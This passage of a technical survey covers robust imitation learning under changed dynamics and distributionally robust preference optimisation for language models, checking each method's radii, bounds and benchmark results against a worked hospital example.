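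$$\min_\pi\;\max_{T\in\mathcal T}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_T^{\pi_D}}\big[L\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi_D(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big],$$

where $L$ measures how far the two policies' actions differ in a state. The set $\mathcal T$ contains every kernel that stays within a total variation distance $\rho'$ of the old one at each state and action. This is a radius for deployment shift, so more demonstrations do not shrink it.

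In the two-state hospital with $\gamma=0.9$, where the doctors always prescribe drug A, a radius of $\rho'=0.2$ lets the adversary raise the share of severe patients from 26% to 51%. The loss of the crude imitation policy from the earlier example then rises from 0.089 to 0.126.

The objective counts the states that the expert would visit, not those that the copied policy would. It therefore leaves out compounding errors.

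### From kernels to occupancy distributions

All the demonstrations come from the old kernel, so the learner cannot sample from $d_T^{\pi_D}$ for any other $T$. Agrawal and colleagues designed BE-DROIL, published in November 2025, to get around this. Its adversary chooses an occupancy distribution $d(s,a,s')$ over states, actions and next states together. Such a distribution already determines a kernel, because $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the share of the time spent in $(s,a)$ that leads to $s'$. The flow constraint then becomes the *balance equation*

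$$\sum_{s'}d(s,a,s')=\pi_D(a\mid s)\Big[(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{\bar s,\bar a}d(\bar s,\bar a,s)\Big],$$

in which no kernel appears. With states and actions alone, the constraint would contain $T$ explicitly, and the learner would have to know it. BE-DROIL also limits the divergence between $d$ and the old occupancy distribution, and it turns the adversary's choice into weights on recorded transitions in the same way as DrilDICE.

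The balance equation excludes distributions that the expert could not produce under any kernel, which Agrawal and colleagues argue makes BE-DROIL less pessimistic than DR-BC. But the equation excludes very little when the adversary can choose the kernel freely, so nearly all of the restriction on the adversary has to come from the radius. Any distribution of states is possible as long as each state gets at least $1-\gamma$ times its starting probability, because a kernel could send every patient to the same mix of next states whatever the treatment. At $\gamma=0.99$, that minimum is 1% of the starting probability.

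### Does the radius limit anything?

BE-DROIL converts a kernel radius into an occupancy radius in two steps. If the kernels differ by at most $\rho'$ at every state and action, the expert's occupancy of states and actions changes by at most $\gamma\rho'/(1-\gamma)$. Adding the next state contributes at most another $\rho'$, so

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(d_T^{\pi_D},d_{T^o}^{\pi_D}\big)\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\rho'}{1-\gamma}+\rho'=\frac{\rho'}{1-\gamma},$$

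where $T^o$ is the old kernel. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound says nothing once $\rho'$ reaches $1-\gamma$, which is only 0.01 at $\gamma=0.99$.

A more careful argument gives a bound that stays below 1. Run the expert under both kernels at once and keep the two trajectories identical for as long as possible. At each step they separate with probability at most $\rho'$, so they still agree after $t$ steps with probability at least $(1-\rho')^t$. Averaging over time with the discount weights gives

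$$\frac{\rho'}{1-\gamma+\gamma\rho'} .$$

No smaller bound holds in general, because the new kernel might send patients with probability $\rho'$ each week to a state that the old kernel never reached and from which nobody returns. The table compares the two bounds at $\gamma=0.99$.

| Kernel radius $\rho'$ | BE-DROIL's occupancy radius | Best possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
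| 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 1 (no limit) | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 5 (no limit) | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 20 (no limit) | 0.96 |

Better algebra helps, then, but a small change at every step can still add up to a very different distribution over a long horizon.

The conversion also loses information when the bound is well below 1. In the two-state hospital, a kernel radius of 0.02 lets the adversary raise the share of severe patients from 26% to 28%. BE-DROIL's occupancy radius is then 0.2, which allows a share of 44%. The adversary can reach 44% by lowering the chance of improvement from 0.6 to 0.35 and the chance of staying mild from 0.9 to 0.83, but the original set allowed each to drop by only 0.02.

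DR-BC's set for the same kernel radius also allows 44%, so here the balance equation gains nothing. In general, it forces the distance between state distributions to be at most $\gamma$ times the distance between the full distributions, but BE-DROIL starts from a radius that is larger by a factor of $1/\gamma$. BE-DROIL's set of state distributions always lies inside DR-BC's, and it can fill it completely. With finitely many states and a good estimate of the old kernel, a learner could avoid the loss by imposing the original limit at each state and action:

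$$\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|d(s,a,s')-T^o(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a)\big|\le\rho'\,d(s,a).$$

This constraint is convex in $d$, and in the example it brings the share back to 28%.

The theory is further from practice for robots. A standard simulator is deterministic, so the same state and action always lead to the same next state. A slight change in gravity moves the next state only slightly, but the total variation distance between the old and new transition kernels is then 1, its maximum. The distance between the two distributions of states, actions and next states is also 1, so no set with a smaller radius contains the changed robot's distribution.

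The recorded data restrict the adversary in the opposite direction. Each recorded robot state and action usually has a single next state, and reweighting the data cannot change it. Enforcing the balance equation exactly would therefore leave the adversary at most one distribution, as with DrilDICE. For a deterministic expert, even the formula for the weights is then the same as DrilDICE's, although DrilDICE assumes that the kernel does not change.

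### BE-DROIL on perturbed robots

Agrawal and colleagues trained on demonstrations from four simulated robots and then changed the robots' physics. They used $\gamma=0.99$ and 100 test runs, and they report the returns as curves, without a table of scores.

| Robot | Expert samples | DR-BC's radius | What changed | BE-DROIL's returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,000 | 0.2 | Gravity, joint damping, thigh stiffness | High, with a gradual decline at the extremes |
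| Ant | 8,000 | 0.6 | Ankle stiffness, hip stiffness, motor range | Nearly constant |
| Walker2d | 6,000 | 0.5 | Gravity, motor range, foot damping | Mild decline |
| HalfCheetah | 3,000 | 0.3 | Back stiffness, joint damping, friction | Best under stiffness, steeper decline under damping and friction |

Plain behavioural cloning deteriorated sharply on all four robots. DR-BC did better, but declined faster than BE-DROIL on every robot except HalfCheetah, where BE-DROIL lost more as damping and friction increased. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that tuning explains the exception, because they used separate settings for DR-BC on each robot but tuned BE-DROIL only on Ant. In preliminary tests, small adjustments to BE-DROIL's learning rate and radius closed most of the gap.

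The paper lists DR-BC's radii but not BE-DROIL's. Even with the best possible conversion for state distributions, radii of 0.2 to 0.6 guarantee protection only against kernel changes of about 0.25% to 1.5% per step. The curves are evidence that reweighting helps these robots cope with changed physics, but the guarantee does not explain them. The tests did not include DrilDICE, so they also don't show whether an adversary designed for changed kernels does better than one designed for uneven records.

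### When the adversary changes the inferred task

A *behaviour foundation model* learns many behaviours in advance from exploratory data without rewards. A vector $z$ (50 numbers in the experiments below) selects one of its policies, $\pi_z$. To imitate an expert, the learner leaves the model unchanged and searches for the $z$ whose policy best matches the demonstrations.

*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) adds an adversary to this search. The adversary's kernel determines which states count most in the match, and therefore which task the learner infers. For example, if the kernel emphasises states where a running robot is close to falling, the best match might be a vector that favours balance over speed.

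The paper offers two versions, both with a radius of 0.8. RBFM-Light allows any distribution of states within a total variation radius, like DR-BC, while RBFM-Heavy adds the balance equation, like BE-DROIL. With RBFM-Light, the worst recorded state gets 80% of the weight and the worst fifth of the states share the rest. With RBFM-Heavy, the radius imposes no limit, because it applies to the soft version of total variation, which never exceeds $\tfrac12\log\cosh(1)+\tfrac12$, or about 0.72.

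Agrawal and colleagues tested twelve tasks on three simulated robots, in 60 combinations of task, physical change and pretraining dataset. Each imitator received four expert trajectories. The changes were often large, with up to 35% more gravity or twice the body mass for a two-legged walker, sideways gravity equivalent to a 37-degree tilt for a four-legged robot, and up to 30% weaker motors for a running robot. In most settings, RBFM-Heavy had the highest returns, RBFM-Light came second, and ordinary task inference deteriorated fastest. With moderate added joint friction, the running robot's performance fell to almost nothing under ordinary inference, but the robot kept moving under RBFM-Heavy.

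| Method | Time per task |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task inference | 1 minute |
| RBFM-Light | 5 minutes |
| RBFM-Heavy | 10 minutes |
| DR-BC | 5 hours 23 minutes |
| BE-DROIL | 6 hours 10 minutes |

Pretraining took about 14 hours, so the robust versions save time overall from about the third task onwards. With 100,000 pretraining transitions, the methods' results were erratic and showed no clear ranking. The robust versions had a consistent advantage only with a million.

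Agrawal and colleagues chose the radius by testing values from 0.2 to 1.0 on one task with increasingly soft ground. Small radii gave higher returns on normal ground, but returns fell sharply on soft ground, and 0.8 gave the best compromise. An offline learner could not run this test. Since 0.8 and 1.0 both exceed the maximum of the soft distance, any difference between their results must come from how training proceeds, not from the sets.

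A pretrained behaviour foundation model also generated the demonstrations. If the learner searched the same model, some vector reproduces the expert with zero loss in every state and is therefore optimal for any ambiguity set. The adversary can then help only if the search is imperfect or there are too few demonstrations to identify that vector. A human expert whom no vector can match would be a harder test, and the choice of states should matter more there.

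### Enforcing the radius with a controller

Control engineers can keep the true system close to the model instead of assuming that it will stay close. *L1-DRAC* (2025), by Gahlawat, Karumanchi and Hovakimyan, describes a controller that runs a prediction of the system alongside the real one. The controller estimates the disturbance from the gap between predicted and measured states, smooths the estimate and subtracts it from the next command. Under suitable assumptions, this keeps the true distribution of states within a known Wasserstein distance of the distribution the model predicts. A slight change in gravity produces a small Wasserstein distance, but it can produce a large total variation distance.

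Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, combine this controller with an imitation method called TaSIL, which matches both the expert's actions and how those actions change with the state. The system receives the imitated action plus the controller's correction. They define the imitation gap as the largest average distance, at any moment, between the true system's state and the state the expert would reach in the model. By the triangle inequality, it is at most

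$$\rho_{\text{TaSIL}}+\rho_{\mathcal L_1}.$$

The first term covers errors in copying the expert and shrinks like $\log n/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The second term covers the difference between the model and the real system and does not depend on $n$. It plays the same role as a shift radius, but engineers can calculate it from the controller's design.

The calculation assumes that the engineer knows limits on how fast the unknown forces and noise grow with the state, and that trajectories that start apart under the expert's policy converge at a known rate. The combined bound also applies only to the starting points in the training data. In a four-dimensional simulation with 20 training trajectories, the imitated policy became unstable when Gahlawat and colleagues added unknown forces and noise. With the controller, the gap stayed bounded over 100 test runs.

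*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues, 2026) combines an estimated radius with an enforced one to plan routes for a vehicle among uncertain obstacles. Sensors supply several samples of where the obstacles may be, so a concentration bound gives the radius $\rho_z$ for the environment. The vehicle has only one actual state at each moment, which is too little to estimate a distribution from, so the controller enforces its radius $\rho_x$. The planner guards against every distribution within $\rho_x+\rho_z$. This is a planning method and does not involve imitation learning.

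*Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, July 2026) extends the same approach to training the imitator. It puts a Wasserstein ball around each state on the expert's trajectory and trains the policy to match the expert under the worst distribution in the ball. The demonstrations don't include the expert's actions at nearby states, so the method extrapolates them from the expert's action and its derivatives at the recorded state. Ordinary records of human behaviour don't contain these derivatives.

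The controller's certified radius also depends on the learned policy, which in turn depends on the radius used in training. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan leave this circular dependence for later work and choose the radius empirically in their experiment. The controller still keeps the system near the model, but the radius used in training is not certified.

### When the expert's old actions are wrong

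All the imitation losses above measure agreement with what the expert did in the old environment. Minimizing them treats a change in dynamics as covariate shift alone, but the correct actions may change too. Suppose the illness becomes resistant, so that drug A now helps a severe patient with probability 0.3 and drug B with probability 0.5. Copying the doctors then earns 5.87 from the severe state, while switching severe patients to B would earn 7.03. But a policy that copies the doctors perfectly has zero loss under every kernel in the set, so no radius would make the learner change it. A larger set over states does not help either, because the doctors' action labels for severe patients are wrong under the new dynamics.

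The robot tests suggest that old actions often remain useful after moderate changes, since the robust imitators kept earning real rewards. But when Agrawal and colleagues restricted the four-legged robot's motor commands far enough, every method's performance collapsed. Running the expert's old policy in the changed environment would test this more directly, by showing how well perfect imitation would do, but neither BE-DROIL's paper nor the later one lists it as a baseline.

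The added controller partly addresses this problem by adjusting the old action so that it has roughly its old effect, but it does not learn a new correct action. Similarly, a doctor might raise the dose when a patient responds less than usual. This works only if the available actions can cancel the change. If resistance to drug A is complete, for example, no dose of it will help.

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan add a penalty that makes the policy depart from the expert when imitation would be unsafe. It applies when the predicted next state is too close to a known boundary. With two boundaries and an allowed risk of 10%, the state must stay about 4.5 radii away from each. In their simulation, a drone learned from ten demonstrations of a circular flight that touched the edge of the safe region. The ordinary imitator entered the unsafe region even with the controller, whereas the new policy turned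 inwards near the edge and followed the circle elsewhere. The experiment added the penalty and the Wasserstein training together, so it does not separate their effects. The penalty also needs a model of the system and a definition of safety, neither of which comes from the demonstrations.

Another option is for the learner to stop. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning When to Stop* that if the expert visits entirely different states in the two environments, even unlimited old demonstrations cannot determine the right actions in the new one. Their learner also receives recordings of the states an expert passes through in the new environment, without the actions. It follows one policy that fits all the old demonstrations and stops when a small group of other policies that also fit them disagrees with it. In the hospital example, the learner would then hand the patient back to a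 doctor.

For deterministic policies, Goel and colleagues prove that the learner rarely stops in the old environment and, in the new one, does nearly as well as the expert until it stops. This holds however much the dynamics change. But the constants are large. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the bound requires about 2 million trajectories from each environment to keep the stopping rate below 10% and the regret below 10% of the maximum cost.

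The basic theorem avoids the objection by assuming that the expert follows the same policy in both environments. If drug A stops working for patients who look the same as before, every policy that fits the old records still prescribes it, so the learner detects no disagreement and continues. An extension allows the experts in the two environments to differ, but its guarantee weakens as the difference grows.

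## Preference data for language models

Developers often tune a language model on a fixed set of human comparisons between responses. Suppose the hospital wants a model that answers patients' questions. For each question, or *prompt* $x$, the current model writes two responses, and an annotator marks the better one. Each record in the resulting *preference dataset* contains the prompt, the two responses, and the annotator's choice. The prompt is the state and the response is the action, so this is a contextual bandit, except that the records contain comparisons instead of rewards.

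The *Bradley–Terry model* connects the two by assuming that

$$\Pr(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $y_1\succ y_2$ means that the annotator prefers $y_1$. A response with one more unit of reward wins 73% of the time. The older method fits the reward $r$ by maximum likelihood. It then trains a policy to maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before this stage. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so the difference in reward equals the *margin*

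$$m=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

If $y_1$ is the preferred response, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and DPO minimises its average over the dataset.

### Sets around the reward model

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum $\theta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$ of $d$ known features. Their ambiguity set contains every weight vector close to the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$:

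$$\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\;c\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\kappa^2 n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the average outer product of the recorded feature differences, $B$ bounds the length of $\theta$, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The set is narrow in directions that many comparisons covered and wide in the others. The radius comes from a concentration bound, so the set contains the true weights with probability at least $1-\delta$.

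The constant $\kappa$ depends on how large rewards can be. For rewards between −1 and 1, $1/\kappa$ is about 5, but for rewards between −5 and 5 it is about 150, which makes the main part of the radius 30 times as large. When one response almost always wins, the comparisons give little information about how much better it is.

The learner picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward over this set. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses where a learner that treats $\hat\theta$ as the true parameter loses at least 0.1 on average for every $n>1$, while the pessimistic learner's loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. They connect this failure, another case of the optimizer's curse, to earlier experiments in which training a policy on a fitted reward first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

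Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to any class of reward functions. They keep every function whose likelihood is nearly as high as the best one's, as CPPO does for transition kernels, and maximise

$$\min_{r}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r]\Big\},$$

where $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference distribution, such as that of the recorded responses. ARMOR also subtracts a reference, to avoid making things worse. Here the reason is that comparisons reveal only differences. Adding a constant to every reward changes no probability in the Bradley–Terry model, so without the reference an adversary could exploit a level of reward that no comparison can determine.

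The guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy the learner wants to match, but the exact search is computationally hard. For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy has a similar effect, since it keeps the policy near responses the data cover. Ordinary DPO therefore already includes some pessimism. *OPRIDE* (2026) instead uses a confidence set to decide which comparison to request next, choosing the one where plausible rewards disagree most about two good policies.

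### Sets around the whole dataset

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, aim to protect against differences between users' preferences and the annotators'. They treat each record (prompt, two responses and label) as one sample and place a set around the joint distribution. Their method is called WDPO with a Wasserstein set and KLDPO with a Kullback–Leibler set. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a total variation set to guard against changes in the prompts.

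For a fixed radius, Xu and colleagues prove that the parameters learned from $n$ comparisons converge to the ones the same robust problem would give with unlimited data. Their bound on the error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. They leave open whether a better proof could close the gap. The theorem does not establish how large the radius must be for the set to contain the new users' preferences.

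The WDPO and KLDPO algorithms are approximations. WDPO adds $\rho_0$ times the root-mean-square slope of the loss. This is accurate when the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but a real difference between annotators and users calls for a fixed radius. KLDPO weights record $i$ in proportion to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, where $\ell_i$ is the record's loss and the practitioner sets $\tau$ directly. At $\tau=0.005$, one of the published settings, a record whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 500 million times the weight. At $\tau=1$, the value selected on held-out data in a later comparison, it gets 1.1 times the weight.

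In one test, Xu and colleagues trained small models on simulated preferences that mostly rewarded fear in a text, then shifted the evaluation towards anger. DPO did best when the evaluation preferences were close to the training preferences and got worse as they moved away, while both robust methods stayed stable.

Their results on general benchmarks are harder to interpret. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.75 on instruction following and 0.22 on mathematics when trained with KLDPO at $\tau=0.01$, compared with 0.62 and 0.03 when trained with DPO. But Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, trained the same base model with plain DPO in a different set-up and got about 0.75 and 0.20 on the same benchmarks. Much of KLDPO's lead may therefore be due to a weak DPO baseline.

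### Sets around each label

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that a set around the whole dataset lets the adversary emphasise prompts and responses that hardly ever occur. Developers largely control that part of the data, and more of it reduces the uncertainty. Disagreement and inconsistency among annotators remain. Their method, DPO-PRO, therefore lets the adversary change only the probability $q$ that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, within a chi-square set of radius $\rho$:

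$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho .$$

The adversary moves $q$ by $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, stopping at 0 or 1, in whichever direction hurts the current policy.

Take $q=0.7$ and $\rho=0.1$. The adversary can move the probability by $\sqrt{0.1\times0.21}=0.145$. Suppose the policy already favours $y_1$ with a margin of 2. Its loss is 0.127 if $y_1$ wins and 2.127 if $y_2$ wins, so the ordinary average is

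$$0.7\times0.127+0.3\times2.127=0.727 .$$

The adversary lowers the probability to 0.555, and the loss rises to

$$0.555\times0.127+0.445\times2.127=1.017 .$$

The increase equals the shift of 0.145 times the margin, so the penalty grows with the policy's confidence.

The robust loss also changes the policy's target margin. The ordinary loss is lowest at $\sigma(m)=0.7$, a margin of 0.85, while the robust loss is lowest at $\sigma(m)=0.555$, a margin of 0.22. With $\beta=0.1$, ordinary DPO would multiply the odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$ by about 4,800 relative to the reference policy, and DPO-PRO by about nine. In general, the robust loss is lowest when $\sigma(m)$ equals the probability in the set closest to one half, so at this radius any pair with $q$ between 0.35 and 0.65 has a target margin of zero.

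If $q$ is the share of $k$ independent votes, a radius of $3.84/k$ gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for one pair. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to about 38 votes. If the vote is seven out of ten, the radius is 0.38 and the pair's target margin is zero. Kim and colleagues instead use the same radius for every pair. In one experiment, they asked a language model to judge each pair ten times and set $\rho=0.1$, about a quarter of the radius required for ten independent votes. Repeated answers from one judge also measure only how inconsistent that judge is, not how far its answers differ from those of the intended users.

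When each pair has only one annotation, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the adversary cannot change it and DPO-PRO reduces to ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with $1-\epsilon$ in that case, which adds another parameter to choose.

The DPO-PRO paper tested its method on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 comparisons, after mixing each pair's preference probability with its reverse. At a 30% mixture, every version of DPO-PRO did worse than both DPO and an earlier robust method on all three measures, although the paper describes DPO-PRO as ahead on the two measures based on a reward model. DPO-PRO's advantage appeared at a 60% mixture.

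#### Rankings of several responses

A total variation set does work with single labels. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, apply one to rankings of $K$ responses, using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry by choosing the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. The robust loss is

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{recorded ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}}\ell .$$

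There are $K!$ rankings, but the worst one simply lists the responses from the policy's lowest score to its highest, so a computer finds it by sorting. For two responses, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma(m)+\rho\max\{m,0\}.$$

When every label favours $y_1$, the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The robust loss, for $\rho$ below one half, is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, which is about 2.9 for $\rho=0.05$.

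Wu and colleagues trained models on lists of four responses and measured the rank correlation between the model's ordering and the clean ordering. When they swapped the two most similar responses in 40% of the training lists, a radius of 0.05 raised an 8-billion-parameter model's correlation from 0.348 to 0.356, but a radius of 0.10 lowered it to 0.333.

### Groups, prompts and preferences

Jian and Yang combine three sets in a method called TPO. Users may come from different groups in new proportions, users within a group may ask different questions, and their preferences between the same two answers may change. Each kind of shift has its own radius:

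- The adversary can change the group proportions within a total variation distance $\rho^{\omega}$.
- Within each group, it can move the prompts' embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the model, within a Wasserstein set of radius $\rho^X$.
- For each pair of responses, it can reverse the label with probability up to $\rho^S$.

The adversary leaves the responses fixed and chooses prompts and labels under separate limits, so the learner can solve the problem in three steps, starting with the innermost. The label step gives the same loss as the listwise method does for two responses. The prompt step then searches for a shift $\Delta$ of the embedding that raises this loss by more than a penalty $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, and the last step gives more weight to groups with high losses.

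In practice, Jian and Yang fix the penalty coefficient $\eta$ instead of optimising it, take a few gradient steps to find $\Delta$, and cap its length for every prompt. The cap makes the set smaller than the Wasserstein set. Their bound on the error in the learned parameters shrinks as $n_{\min}^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. If the smallest group had 1% of 10,000 comparisons, the bound would depend on $n_{\min} = 100$.

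TPO was tested on a dataset of emotional texts, with six artificial groups formed by clustering. The table shows the percentage of preferences that a 0.5-billion-parameter model got right, with the worst group's percentage in brackets.

| Method | Unshifted | Group shift | Preference shift | All three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 (77.8) | 81.8 (76.2) | 82.9 (78.2) | 82.6 (76.4) |
| WDPO | 84.9 (84.1) | 82.7 (78.9) | 84.0 (81.5) | 84.2 (78.8) |
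| TPO, groups only | 84.9 (77.3) | 83.0 (76.8) | 82.3 (79.2) | 82.1 (76.1) |
| TPO, prompts only | 85.9 (83.8) | 82.8 (80.4) | 85.0 (83.0) | 84.4 (79.7) |
| TPO, preferences only | 85.6 (78.3) | 82.8 (78.0) | 83.3 (80.0) | 83.2 (76.1) |
| TPO | 87.0 (85.1) | 84.6 (81.7) | 85.4 (82.3) | 85.3 (79.9) |

The full method has the highest average in every column, but its individual parts are not always the best protection against the shifts they are named after. When preferences changed, protecting only the prompts worked better than protecting only the preferences. When the group proportions changed, protecting only the prompts also helped the worst group more than reweighting the groups did. Perturbing embeddings may simply be a good general regulariser.

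Jian and Yang also reversed some training labels. TPO was the most accurate when an attacker reversed many of the clearest preferences, but a method designed for random reversals did better when the reversals were random.

### What robustness costs without a shift

Some robust methods lose accuracy when the test data match the training data.

| Test on unshifted data | Ordinary method | Robust method |
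|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, wins by reward model | DPO: 29.8% | DPO-PRO: 32.6% at $\rho=0.008$, 27.2% at $\rho=0.1$ |
| UltraFeedback, wins by language-model judge | DPO: 43.8% | DPO-PRO: 43.2% at $\rho=0.008$, 40.3% at $\rho=0.1$ |
| Public-health task, wins by language-model judge | DPO: 55.0% | DPO-PRO: 35.3% at $\rho=0.1$ |
| Rank correlation, 8-billion model | Plackett–Luce: 0.362 | Robust version: 0.347 at $\rho=0.05$, 0.340 at $\rho=0.10$ |
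| Emotional texts, 0.5-billion model | DPO: 86.9% | WDPO: 84.9%, TPO: 87.0% |
| Emotional texts, 1-billion model | DPO: 88.8% | WDPO: 87.5% |

The largest loss is in the public-health task, where a language model designs rules for allocating phone calls to mothers. This figure is also the least reliable, because DPO-PRO's win rate there rose from 35.3% to 63.9% when Kim and colleagues added noise to the training labels, which suggests large differences between runs.

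Lower accuracy on unshifted data does not always come with better accuracy under shift. On the 1-billion-parameter model, WDPO's average accuracy was below DPO's both on unshifted data and under all four kinds of shift that Jian and Yang tested.

### Who chooses the radius

Users of these DPO variants set the radius, or a parameter that stands in for it, by hand or by tuning. Wu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method. This limitation can be avoided, at least for sampling error.

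Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, drop the Bradley–Terry model, which cannot represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For each pair of responses, they estimate the probability that one is preferred to the other. Their uncertainty set contains all preference probabilities whose Kullback–Leibler divergences from these estimates, summed over all pairs, stay within a limit. The learner then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case win rate over this set and all competitors, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If the set contains the true preferences, the policy's true win rate against any competitor is at least this worst-case rate.

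They leave the radius to experts or users but note that concentration inequalities could supply it. With four responses and 100 independent votes on each of the six pairs, the usual large-sample approximation gives a 95% radius of about 0.063. The adversary could use the whole radius on one pair and lower a preference of 0.7 to about 0.53. This radius accounts only for sampling error, not for any difference between annotators and patients.

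### Labels that are wrong in the same way

Suppose annotators choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time because it looks more thorough, while patients would choose the shorter one 60% of the time. More votes from the same annotators only make the estimate of the annotators' preference more precise. A confidence set around the reward model then shrinks around a reward that overvalues length, and its guarantee doesn't extend from the annotators' reward to the patients'.

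A larger radius does not correct the error either. With DPO-PRO's chi-square set, the learner still favours the longer answer at any radius below 0.04, and favours neither answer above that. The set contains the patients' true preference once the radius reaches 0.17, but no radius makes the learner favour the shorter answer, because the best-fitting probability is always the member of the set closest to one half. A policy might still get this pair right by generalising from other, correctly labelled pairs, but not if the same bias affects every pair.

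A Kullback–Leibler set around the whole dataset contains only reweightings of the recorded comparisons, so it cannot represent preferences that no annotator expressed. If each pair has one label and all the labels are wrong, a total variation set must have a radius of 1 to contain the true distribution, and it then contains every distribution.

Two of the experiments come close to this case. In Kim and colleagues' 60% mixture, a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.42, so the training data slightly favor the wrong response in every pair. DPO's win rate, as judged by the reward model, fell from 29.8% to 21.8%, while DPO-PRO with $\rho=0.1$ reached 24.1%. All the mixed preferences lie between 0.4 and 0.6, where this radius gives a target margin of zero, so the exact solution would leave the model as it was before tuning. DPO-PRO probably did better than DPO because it learned less from the misleading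 data.

In the other experiment, Wu and colleagues moved a worse response to the top of every training list. With the ordinary listwise loss, the 8-billion-parameter model's rank correlation fell from 0.362 to 0.103. The robust loss raised it only to 0.146 at the better radius, and two methods with confidence sets around the whole dataset gave correlations slightly below zero. Those two methods give more weight to records with high losses, which can include the mislabelled ones.

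To detect the bias towards length, the hospital would need comparisons from outside the original file, which it could get by asking patients directly. With 400 independent comparisons, the estimated share would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to reveal a gap of 20 points.
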